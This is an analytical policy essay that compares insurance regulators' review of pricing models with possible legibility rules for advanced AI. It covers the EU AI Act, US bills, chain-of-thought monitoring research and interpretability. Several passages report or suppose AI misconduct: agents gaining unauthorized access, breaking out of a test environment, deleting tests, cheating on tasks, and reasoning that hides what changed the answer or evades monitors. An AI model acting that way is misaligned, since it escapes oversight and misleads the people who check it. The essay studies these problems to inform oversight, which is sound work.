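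The ACLI, the trade association for life insurers, replied that the draft didn't clearly identify the regulatory gap it was meant to close. It wanted the NAIC to leave out data vendors and make registration voluntary. The gap seems clear from the regulators' complaint about information that insurers don't have, and voluntary registration would do little about vendors that don't want to answer. But the ACLI had a point about scale, because a rule covering everyone who supplies data to insurers could apply to a very large number of companies. By March 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026), the regulators were considering changes that might narrow the registration requirements.

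The July 2026 draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is much narrower. Its first phase covers only pricing and underwriting for property and casualty insurance. It would cover a roof score that sets a premium or leads to a rejection, but a score used only to decide whom to advertise to or how to handle a claim would be left to a later phase. Until then, the draft itself could lead insurers to shift a little of their use of third-party models to advertising and claims handling.

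### The 2026 evaluation pilot

Since March 2026, twelve states have been testing a set of questions about insurers' AI, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Some states have used it in examinations they had already planned, and others have sent it as a separate questionnaire. It is not a new law, a certification or a rating, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) notes.

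Insurers disliked the plan from the start. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) describes a joint letter in which their trade groups complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no fixed end, and could lead to penalties based on a questionnaire that was still a draft. The groups asked the NAIC to use the answers only to improve the questions. Companies might then have answered more frankly, but regulators could hardly promise to ignore a serious violation they found.

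The pilot's scope also grew. An earlier draft had dropped its definition of GLMs because they were outside the tool's scoring scope, according to Insurance Business' *NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot*. The NAIC's September 2026 draft, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, treats GLMs as a machine learning technique and warns that they too can cause unfair discrimination. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported the broader scope on September 17.

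Including GLMs makes the answers far more useful for studying displacement. The supplement's first form asks an insurer to count its models by function and type, and to report separately those that affect consumers directly. This is how an invented insurer might fill in part of it:

| Function | GLMs | Generative or agentic models | Other AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratemaking | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Underwriting | 1 | 1 | 7 |
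| Marketing | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claims | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Generative models produce text or images, while agentic models can carry out a series of steps, such as looking up a policy and updating a record. An insurer with these counts uses legible models where the state reviews prices and complex ones elsewhere, as we would expect from displacement. But the insurer would have much the same counts if it simply found GLMs adequate for tables of numbers and used neural networks for photographs.

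A regulator could learn more by asking an insurance group to complete the form separately for its licensed companies and its surplus-lines company. If the licensed companies priced home insurance with GLMs and the surplus-lines company used GBMs for similar houses, rate review would be a likely reason for the difference. The form also asks how many systems the insurer introduced in recent months, so collecting it repeatedly could show whether insurers start using complex models in underwriting soon after a state tightens its pricing rules.

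The answers are confidential, so researchers may never see them. Regulators may also let an insurer decide which models are important enough to count, and the insurer sets its own criteria for the "high-risk" models it has to describe in detail. A new question covers how the company ensures that its AI models are explainable. Imsirovic said the answer he hears most consistently to governance questions is that a human is "in the loop", and that he learns mostly from conversation, with little documentation. He suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged a model's result and changed it. The NAIC planned to consider a final version of the supplement at its fall 2026 meeting.

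### Connecticut's December 2026 proposal

Connecticut, one of the pilot states, already asked insurers based in the state to certify each year that they comply with its AI bulletin. It now proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, December 4, 2026). Ongoing testing could catch a change in a vendor's score that a yearly certificate would miss.

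Insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by an AI system. A GBM that predicts a driver's claims takes no actions, so this requirement makes most sense for agents that can approve a claim or change a policy. Imsirovic told the NAIC group in August that insurers were mostly running such agents in early pilots, and that most deployments he saw were in lower-stakes roles such as answering common questions.

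## What would legibility requirements ask of advanced AI, and what would they cost?

A legibility requirement for advanced AI could cover any of four things: documents about a system, an explanation of each decision that affects someone, written reasoning that a person or a monitoring program can follow, or internal workings that a person can understand. The law already requires many of the documents and some of the explanations. As of December 2026, no major law or bill in the European Union or the United States appears to require readable reasoning or understandable internal workings.

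| Requirement | Existing law | Postponed or proposed | What current methods deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | EU duties on general-purpose models, state rules on safety plans and incidents | EU duties on high-risk systems, three bills in Congress | Records of how a company trained and tested a model |
| Explanation of a decision | Some rights in credit and data protection law | An EU right covering high-risk systems, whose current effect is unclear | Plausible explanations that can be wrong |
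| Readable reasoning | No requirement, though an EU code involves reporting on it | Calls for legislation | Mostly readable text that can leave out what mattered |
| Understandable internals | No requirement | No requirement in the main bills | Explanations of small parts of small models |

Each requirement could impose a capability tax, which is the performance, speed or money an AI developer gives up to meet a safety or oversight requirement. Researchers have measured some of these taxes for readable reasoning and, less completely, for understandable internals. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for documents or explanations.

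### Documents and disclosure in the EU

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to record how they trained and tested each model and to give regulators that record on request. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, did not suspend or defer these duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. A provider can comply even if nobody understands the model, because the record covers what the company did and how the model performed.

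The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that companies and governments use in hiring, education and law enforcement. This category includes systems that price life and health insurance for individuals, but not car insurance. Article 13, which comes closest to a legibility requirement, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A credit-scoring system might meet this requirement with a good manual that explains what the scores mean and gives the system's error rates, even if no one at the bank using it could follow the calculation.

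None of this applies yet. The amendment postponed the main duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay is meant to give companies time to prepare while the technical standards are unfinished. The amendment also simplified the documentation for smaller companies.

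Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026. They require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark images, audio, video and text that AI has generated. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. These disclosures do not explain why a system gave a particular answer.

### Testing and release in the United States

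State laws in the US also focus on what a company does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and several international frameworks. Nearly all of these require companies to protect their models from theft or unauthorized access, and many also require incident reports. RAISE requires reports within 72 hours, while California's deadlines depend on how serious the incident is.

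The federal government has relied on review before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that Roll Call described as voluntary, but the arrangement may be less optional in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The White House also has an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

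Three bills before Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' description of the bills.

| Bill | Who tests the model | Main rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
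| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The company needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

These rules all govern testing or release, and a model can pass a test without being legible. Suppose an auditor gives an AI agent 100 programming tasks in which it could cheat, and it cheats on three. The auditor can report a 3% cheating rate without knowing why the agent cheated. But as with tests of pricing models, that rate may not hold for kinds of tasks that nobody thought to include.

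The bills do call for more information, in the form of documentation. An outline of the SAFE AI Act includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, included independent audits and model cards, which are short published descriptions of a model and its test results (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

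The SAFE AI Act could indirectly lead to a legibility requirement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The center might decide that people can't meaningfully oversee AI agents whose reasoning they can't read. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

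### Explaining individual decisions

People who are refused a loan or a job usually want to know what would have changed the result. US credit law already gives rejected applicants a right to specific reasons. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, although proposed amendments to that law are under negotiation.

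Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems seriously affects someone. The organization that made the decision has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether this right has any practical effect yet. White & Case say the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on that reading it already applies. But Chapter III also contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and a company could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

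With current methods, it is easier to get an explanation from an AI model than to check that the explanation is correct. If an employer asks a language model why it rejected an applicant, the model will write a fluent answer. But it generates that answer after the decision, and it may have no reliable access to the calculation that led to the rejection.

A better check is to change the input and run the model again. If an application mentions that the applicant is 58, the employer can remove the age, keep everything else, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the model recommends rejection in 9 of 10 runs with the age and only 4 of 10 without it, age probably mattered. Ten runs is a small sample, though, and the applicant's graduation year could still reveal the age. The method also becomes expensive when an agent reaches a decision after hundreds of steps, because changing one step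 can change all the later ones.

### The case for readable reasoning

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this as training models to "think out loud". Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that fails its tests. If the agent writes that it would be quicker to delete the tests, a person or a second AI model can read that and stop the agent before it acts.

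Such warnings have become more valuable as agents have caused real harm. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also describes how Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies. The paper argues that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability, meaning how well people can examine an AI system.

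*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, July 2025) makes the best-known case for preserving readable reasoning. Part of its argument depends on how a transformer, the usual type of neural network in a language model, works. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. The standard design can send a result from the top back to the bottom only by writing it down as a token and reading it again. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write out intermediate results as text.

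A difficult plan to deceive people might therefore leave traces in the model's written reasoning. Monitoring that reasoning gives less protection against simple misbehavior that the model can carry out without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues said monitoring would miss some misbehavior, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. They also wanted developers to consider how development decisions affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the reasoning to predict or detect what a model does.

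A regulator would need to turn this into a threshold, but Korbak and colleagues considered it unclear how much monitorability would be enough for safety in a given area. They also said that a test may need to include a person or model actively trying to evade the monitor.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores that measure part of how monitorable a model's reasoning is. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same answer. A solution in clear English that skips from the question to the answer is legible but has poor coverage. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wrote instructions that let a language model assign both scores. They checked the scores on reasoning they had deliberately damaged, then found high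 monitorability in several leading models. They recommend using the measure alongside tests against deliberately evasive models.

The nearest thing to an official rule is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies join voluntarily. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and the code has companies report it to the AI Office, which supervises such models under the Act, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A duty to report monitorability does not oblige a company to maintain it, so a company could report that its new model is harder to monitor and still release it. Some companies' plans also mention readable reasoning. A safety framework published by METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, lists "chain-of-thought transparency" among the mitigations for use during development or deployment.

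### Does the reasoning show what determined the answer?

A model can write clear reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model chooses answer B, but switches to C when the question includes a note that a professor favors C. If the model then writes a page of chemistry supporting C and never mentions the professor, its reasoning omits what changed the answer.

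Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, review earlier research in which written reasoning left out influences of this kind, justified decisions after the fact, or failed to mention that the model was exploiting a flaw in its task. They also cite studies in which access to the reasoning substantially improved monitoring. They attribute the mixed results to training, which shapes the reasoning to help the model produce a good answer but doesn't ensure that it contains the information a monitor needs for another purpose, such as detecting a lie.

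The page of chemistry could get full marks for both legibility and coverage, because it might be perfectly clear and contain everything a person needs to arrive at C. Meeting a legal threshold based only on these scores would therefore show regulators that the reasoning is readable and complete, but not that the model used it.

Training that rewards or penalizes a model's reasoning text can also make that text less informative. A model that passes a monitorability test in January could therefore fail it in June after retraining, so a single review before release wouldn't be enough.

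### What readable reasoning costs

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran an early experiment on training a model to be easy to check. They used school mathematics problems and found that training only for correct answers could make the solutions less legible. To counter this, they trained a small "verifier" model to predict whether a solution was right, and a larger model to write solutions in two roles. They rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played the "helpful prover", and for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier when it played the "sneaky prover". They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

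During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although that prover had trained only with the small verifier. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so training also produced more convincing errors.

The helpful prover's accuracy rose, but it may still be lower than if the same model had been trained only to be correct. The capability tax is the difference between the two. If the model trained only to be correct solved 90 problems out of 100 and the helpful prover solved 84, the tax would be six percentage points, even if the helpful prover had started at 70.

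Anwar and colleagues measured a different tax, which a developer pays in longer reasoning. Each token costs computing time, so developers have a reason to train models to reason briefly. The researchers took GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and gave it 200 steps of training that rewarded shorter reasoning when the answer was correct. Another AI model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. The monitorability score combines the two:

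monitorability = √(legibility × coverage)

Reasoning with full marks for legibility but only 2 for coverage scores √8, or about 2.8.

They then tried to restore what the model had lost. For each question, the model wrote several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. The new training rewarded a piece of reasoning if it made its own answer easier to predict than the other pieces did:

reward = (1 / length of the answer) × [ln P(answer given its own reasoning) − ln(average P(answer given each piece of reasoning))]

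Suppose the model writes four pieces of reasoning, and the probability of a particular single-token answer is 0.8 given the first, 0.4 given the second, and 0.2 given each of the other two. The average is 0.4, so if the first piece produced the answer, its reward is ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If the probability were 0.8 given any of the four, the reward would be zero, because it would make no difference which one an observer had read.

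The training concentrated on the least informative reasoning. It also penalized changes in which answers follow from a given piece of text, which makes it costly for the model to develop a private code. No monitor took part, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade. These are the results for a hard science test, a mathematics competition and a broad test of knowledge:

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
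|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |

On the science test, the model regained more than half of the lost monitorability and gave up about a fifth of the token savings. Suppose shortening had cut the reasoning from 10,000 tokens to 6,000. After the extra training, the model would use about 6,800 tokens, 13% more than the shortened model. Under a rule that prohibited shortening, it would use all 10,000. The number of extra tokens therefore depends greatly on whether a rule sets a standard for the reasoning or restricts how a developer can train the model.

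The extra training preserved or improved the model's performance on the mathematics and knowledge tests. The tax in this experiment was therefore mostly longer reasoning, plus the training itself, which the percentages don't include. The recovery was weakest in mathematics, where the model kept less than three-quarters of its savings and regained less than a quarter of what it had lost.

The scores may understate the problem. Shortening lowered the average science score by only 8%, but the average doesn't show whether a monitor would have needed the missing sentences. Anwar and colleagues partly addressed this by also taking the lowest score among four attempts at each question. The extra training recovered 60.8% of the loss on that stricter measure.

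### Reasoning in internal vectors

A developer could save more by letting the model do some of its reasoning without writing anything. A transformer represents information internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. To write a token, the model reduces a vector to one choice from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 18 bits of information, while a vector of 8,000 16-bit numbers can hold 128,000 bits. The model won't use all of that space, but it could pass on much more at each step if it fed the vector back into its layers instead of writing a token. It might then need fewer steps, and none of them would be used for grammar.

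The same feature makes such reasoning hard to monitor. The numbers in the vectors have no agreed meanings, so a person who printed them would see thousands of decimals where a chain of thought would have a sentence. Korbak and colleagues noted that models that reason this way limit what people can see even if training has not encouraged them to hide anything. The scratch paper argument also weakens, because the model can carry out a long calculation without writing the steps in text.

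This became a practical concern in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", also called opaque recurrence. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that models would eventually reason almost entirely in vectors.

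Astra's use of the technique appears to be limited. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's coauthors, replied that preserving and using chain-of-thought monitoring was "a core goal" of the company's research. Constantin reports that he has also warned against a race that would make AI systems impossible to monitor. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought laws might be needed to prevent a "race to the bottom".

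Such a law could restrict a model's architecture, for instance by limiting how many times it may run its layers before it writes a token. An inspector with access to the design could check this fairly easily, whereas nobody can yet check whether a model's written reasoning is complete and honest. But the limit would only ensure that the model still needs to write out its reasoning, and what it writes could still be misleading. No public comparison seems to show how much speed or accuracy Astra would lose without recurrence.

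### Understanding the internals

The most demanding requirement would be for people to understand the network itself. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, nearly every unit connects to many others, and the same connection can contribute to many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by forcing most of the network's weights to be zero during training. An analyst can ignore those weights because they have no effect.

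They then looked for circuits, the small groups of units and connections that perform a particular task. One task was to predict whether a piece of text in a computer program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers removed parts of the network until only those needed for the task remained. Averaged over their tasks, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted text about equally well. As a check, the researchers also deleted only the circuit, and performance on the task fell severely.

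The 16-fold figure compares models that perform similarly but need different amounts of computing. A model in which most weights are zero generally has to be larger to perform as well, and standard chips save little time on the zeros. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser reduced capability, although larger models improved the tradeoff between capability and interpretability. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading models are thousands of times larger than that.

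Developers might avoid some of the cost of legibility by keeping their dense model and studying a sparse one trained alongside it. Gao and colleagues built "bridges" to translate between the two models' internal vectors. The sparse model then plays much the same role as a surrogate GLM, and Rudin's objection applies to it too, because the developer would still use the dense model.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. The dense models included Pythia-70m, which has only about 70 million weights. Even if an analyst could explain every weight in a much larger network, a list of billions of explanations might be no easier to understand than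 the 1,101-page table in Allstate's Maryland filing. A law requiring understandable internals today would therefore amount to a ban on the leading models, because no developer could comply.

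## Does the insurance experience carry over to advanced AI?

The insurance experience is a good guide to rules for narrow AI systems that score people, such as credit models, but a poor one for general AI systems. Car insurers can use a legible pricing model that is usually nearly as accurate as a more complex one, whereas nobody knows how to build a legible equivalent of a leading language model. The lessons about what a rule covers and how companies avoid it carry over better, because they depend on what companies gain by escaping the rule.

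Few authors have drawn this comparison. Harrington (2018), in the trade magazine Carrier Management, wrote that rate regulation "offers a glimpse" of the questions that arise when machines make complex decisions faster than people can comprehend, though he thought insurance had not yet reached that point. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) discusses insurance as an example of a highly regulated industry. But AI governance researchers usually borrow from nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) addresses a different question, whether insurers could oversee AI companies by selling them cover. The premises below are therefore a reconstruction, and most of the comparisons between the two fields are untested inferences.

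### The optimistic argument

An optimist could argue that a legibility requirement would make advanced AI safer at a tolerable cost, provided that four things are true:

- A legible model exists that performs nearly as well as the best opaque one.
- Reviewers can use what they read to find defects.
- The rule covers the uses that matter.
- Companies can't easily leave the rule's reach.

The argument needs all four. If reviewers can't use what they read, for example, a developer pays the capability tax and nobody is safer.

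### Does a nearly equal legible model exist?

The accuracy comparisons showed that simple, legible models are as accurate as complex ones for car insurance, or nearly as accurate. But for wildfire insurance, California's legible 20-year average was a bad substitute for a catastrophe model.

Noise probably explains why simple models do so well on car insurance. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the "Rashomon set", the models that predict about equally well. They showed that when data are noisier, this set tends to be a larger share of all the models an analyst could choose from, so it is more likely to contain a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports a similar result for credit, where a single small decision tree matches the accuracy of opaque models on data from FICO, the credit scoring company.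 The organizers of the competition that released the data had thought no such model existed.

Cynthia Rudin's case for legible models depends on the Rashomon effect, but she cautions in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that the effect may be weaker for problems without much noise. Many of the tasks people give advanced AI have little noise, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Car insurance has much more, because most of the variation in next year's claims is due to chance, even after accounting for drivers' characteristics.

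Small losses in accuracy can also compound when a task has many steps. An AI agent that must get 50 steps in a row right will finish about 61% of jobs if it is 99% accurate on each step, but only about 22% if it is 97% accurate. By contrast, a pricing model makes one prediction per customer, and its errors in different customers' prices partly cancel out in the insurer's total.

The two kinds of system also differ in their inputs and outputs. A pricing model turns perhaps a few dozen characteristics into one amount of money, so a table of factors can describe it completely. A general AI system accepts almost any text and can respond with an essay, a program or a series of actions on a computer, and no comparable table exists. Gao and colleagues, who built the most readable language models discussed earlier, wrote in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that such models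 are "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

The optimist has a better case if the requirement is for readable reasoning rather than understandable internals. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The developer pays for more computing, a cost OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax", but still gets a model that can do the same work. A requirement for understandable internals would prevent developers from building a model that capable. The tax could grow, though, if reasoning in vectors turns out to be much more efficient than reasoning in text.

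### Can reviewers use what they read?

Insurance reviewers struggled even with GLMs. Kuo and Lupton cite a 2017 NAIC survey in which regulators most often named complicated filings and a lack of resources or expertise as obstacles to reviewing predictive models. Lynch reports in *Regulators and the predictive modeling challenge* that Dorothy Andrews, the statistician who reviewed filings, advised insurers to keep their models simple enough for a six-year-old. The best-documented discoveries came mostly from rating tables and proposed premiums, not from working out how a model made its predictions.

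Those reviewers knew what they were looking for, such as customers with equal risks who would pay different prices, and they could eventually compare a model's predictions with actual claims. Reviewers of general AI have no comparable measure of success for most tasks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that there is less agreement on what an AI evaluation should measure than on the outcome of a drug trial or a standard for safe aircraft.

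Reading a network's internals is also slow. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent roughly one researcher-day on each. At that pace, explaining 10,000 such circuits would take 40 people a year, and a leading model's important behaviors are unlikely to be that simple.

The effort can still be worthwhile. One circuit estimated how deeply nested a list was by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a longer list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close its brackets incorrectly. It did, and longer lists caused the same error in ordinary dense models of similar ability. A tester who hadn't read the circuit might never have thought of trying longer lists. An insurance reviewer gets the same benefit from going through a list of factors, but in AI it has so far been shown only for very small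 models.

A second AI model can read written reasoning much faster than a human reviewer can. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. But an outside reviewer may not see the same text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives its customers summaries of the reasoning, and some Anthropic models leave it out by default. A law could give regulators the full text in confidence, as some states do with insurers' trade secrets.

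Another difference is that an approved table of factors stays the same until the insurer files a new one, whereas an AI model can change when it is retrained or when a customer connects it to new tools. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that traditional model review in banking also assumes stable outputs between reviews.

### Does the rule cover the important uses, and can companies leave?

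Rate review doesn't cover most underwriting, marketing and claims models, but every car insurance policy has a price, so the review does cover the main product. An ordinary insurer needs a state license and can't avoid the state's rules without giving up its customers there. Surplus lines are the main exception, mostly for property insurance.

AI developers have more ways to avoid legibility requirements than insurers do. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), developers will first use their most advanced systems internally. A rule that applies only once a system is released to the public would not cover this period. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred, so a company could use a system in its daily operations without any obligations.

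An insurer can use a GBM that it never files to choose the variables for a GLM. This does little harm, because the reviewer still sees every factor in the approved plan. Internal use of AI is more worrying, because if a developer lets an illegible model design the training of its next model, a reviewer who examines only the finished product may learn very little about what the first model contributed.

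Developers can also release a model in another country or publish its weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, a regulator can't recall every copy, and users can retrain the model in ways that make its reasoning less readable. Insurance has no equivalent. A policy is worthless without a company to pay the claims, so the regulator always has somebody to hold responsible.

These differences make the last two premises weaker for AI than for insurance, but regulation isn't hopeless. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, which makes them easier to find than thousands of insurers. A country can also apply its rules to any developer that sells there, even if it trains its models elsewhere.

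### How much harm could a missed defect do?

If a reviewer misses a bad factor, some customers pay the wrong price until somebody notices. The insurer can refund the difference, even when it is as large as the $10.5 million in Allstate's Maryland plan. Approving prices so low that the insurer fails would be a much worse mistake, but states have funds that pay claims when that happens.

An AI agent can do damage within hours that no refund will undo. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a breach of Australian government websites by autonomous OpenAI agents and the Hugging Face breach described earlier. It points out that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting in California. S.B. 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior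 outside an evaluation.

Advanced AI could do more harm than a faulty insurance pricing model, which justifies a larger capability tax. A rule that removed a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage would be worth up to $100 million a year on average. The review also needs to be more reliable. Catching nine defects in ten would be excellent for car insurance, where refunds can follow the missed defect, but it might be far from enough for agents with access to power grids or hospital networks.

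### The pessimistic argument

A pessimist could conclude from the same facts that a legibility requirement would backfire. Developers have more reason to avoid the rule the more performance they lose by complying. If the rule is narrow, they can use their best models where it doesn't apply. The most capable and least legible models would then end up where there is the least oversight, and the public might be worse off than if regulators had allowed those models and monitored them.

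Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, provides numbers for the first step. He used data from a retailer that had mailed a $10-off promotion to randomly chosen households, and looked for the most profitable rule for choosing customers that fits in one sentence. The best three-part rule earned 7.5% less than the best opaque model, or 23 cents less per customer. For a company with 10 million customers, that is $2.3 million a month. Zhang compared this with a $20 million fine under EU data protection law and a 10% chance of enforcement:

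expected fine = $20 million × 0.10 = $2 million

On these assumptions, the company would save $300,000 by ignoring the law. (If it kept the opaque model for a year and risked only one fine, it would save far more.) Zhang suggests that regulators could raise the fine or enforce the law more often. To remove the incentive, they need

fine > cost of complying / probability of enforcement

which here means a fine above $23 million. Suppose instead that complying would cost an AI developer $500 million. With the same 10% chance of enforcement, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion. If the developer used the model only internally and the chance fell to 1%, the fine would have to exceed $50 billion, which might be more than the company could pay.

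However, enforcement may be more likely for the largest developers. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang said regulators tend to pursue big companies because the fines are a percentage of global revenue, while less visible companies may decide that compliance isn't worth the cost.

Evidence on relocation comes mainly from taxes. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI tokens, acknowledges research showing that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways a badly designed tax can fail, such as when companies use loopholes, deliberately stay just below a threshold, or treat the tax as a fee for carrying on as before. A legibility requirement might cause similar behavior, but it isn't a tax, and a developer can't avoid it by moving its head office if the rule applies wherever the developer sells.

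The insurance record supports the pessimist only modestly, because it doesn't show that review pushed complex models out of pricing. But car insurers had little accuracy to gain by avoiding review, so their behavior can't show what companies would do if complying meant losing most of a model's abilities.

### Wider coverage and a common standard

A broader rule could address the pessimist's objection. If it covers internal use as well as public release, a developer can't avoid it by using a model only internally. If every country with a leading developer adopts it, relocating won't help either. A common standard would also protect a developer that complies from losing customers to a less legible rival, as a uniform rule does for insurers. This argument seems right but incomplete, and nobody appears to have measured these effects for AI.

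The comparison with insurers understates what the public could lose from legibility requirements for AI. Much of what an insurer gains from a better pricing model comes from attracting rivals' customers who are cheaper to insure, so the public may lose little if all insurers give up such models. But a more capable AI model can fix software or help with research that a weaker one can't manage. If every developer's models lose 10% of their performance, no developer falls behind the others, but customers still go without the work that the more capable models would have done.

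A common standard also makes cheating more valuable. If nine of ten developers accept a large loss of capability, the tenth can sell something nobody else offers. A broad rule therefore requires checking compliance inside companies, especially where a developer could profit from a model without releasing it. The rule also cannot affect capable models whose weights are already public.

### Three ways to write the rule

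A regulator could require a simpler model, require a legible surrogate or reasoning record alongside a complex one, or let specialists audit the complex model. The table lists the main strengths and gaps of each option.

| Rule | Would detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Require a simpler model | A strange factor or rule, even if nobody thought to test for it | Wrong data about a customer, and other models used elsewhere |
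| Require a surrogate or reasoning record | Broad patterns, and plans that a model writes down | Cases where the surrogate is wrong, and influences the reasoning leaves out |
| Let specialists audit a complex model | Known kinds of fault, including some that outputs alone don't reveal | Kinds of fault nobody anticipated, and changes after the audit |

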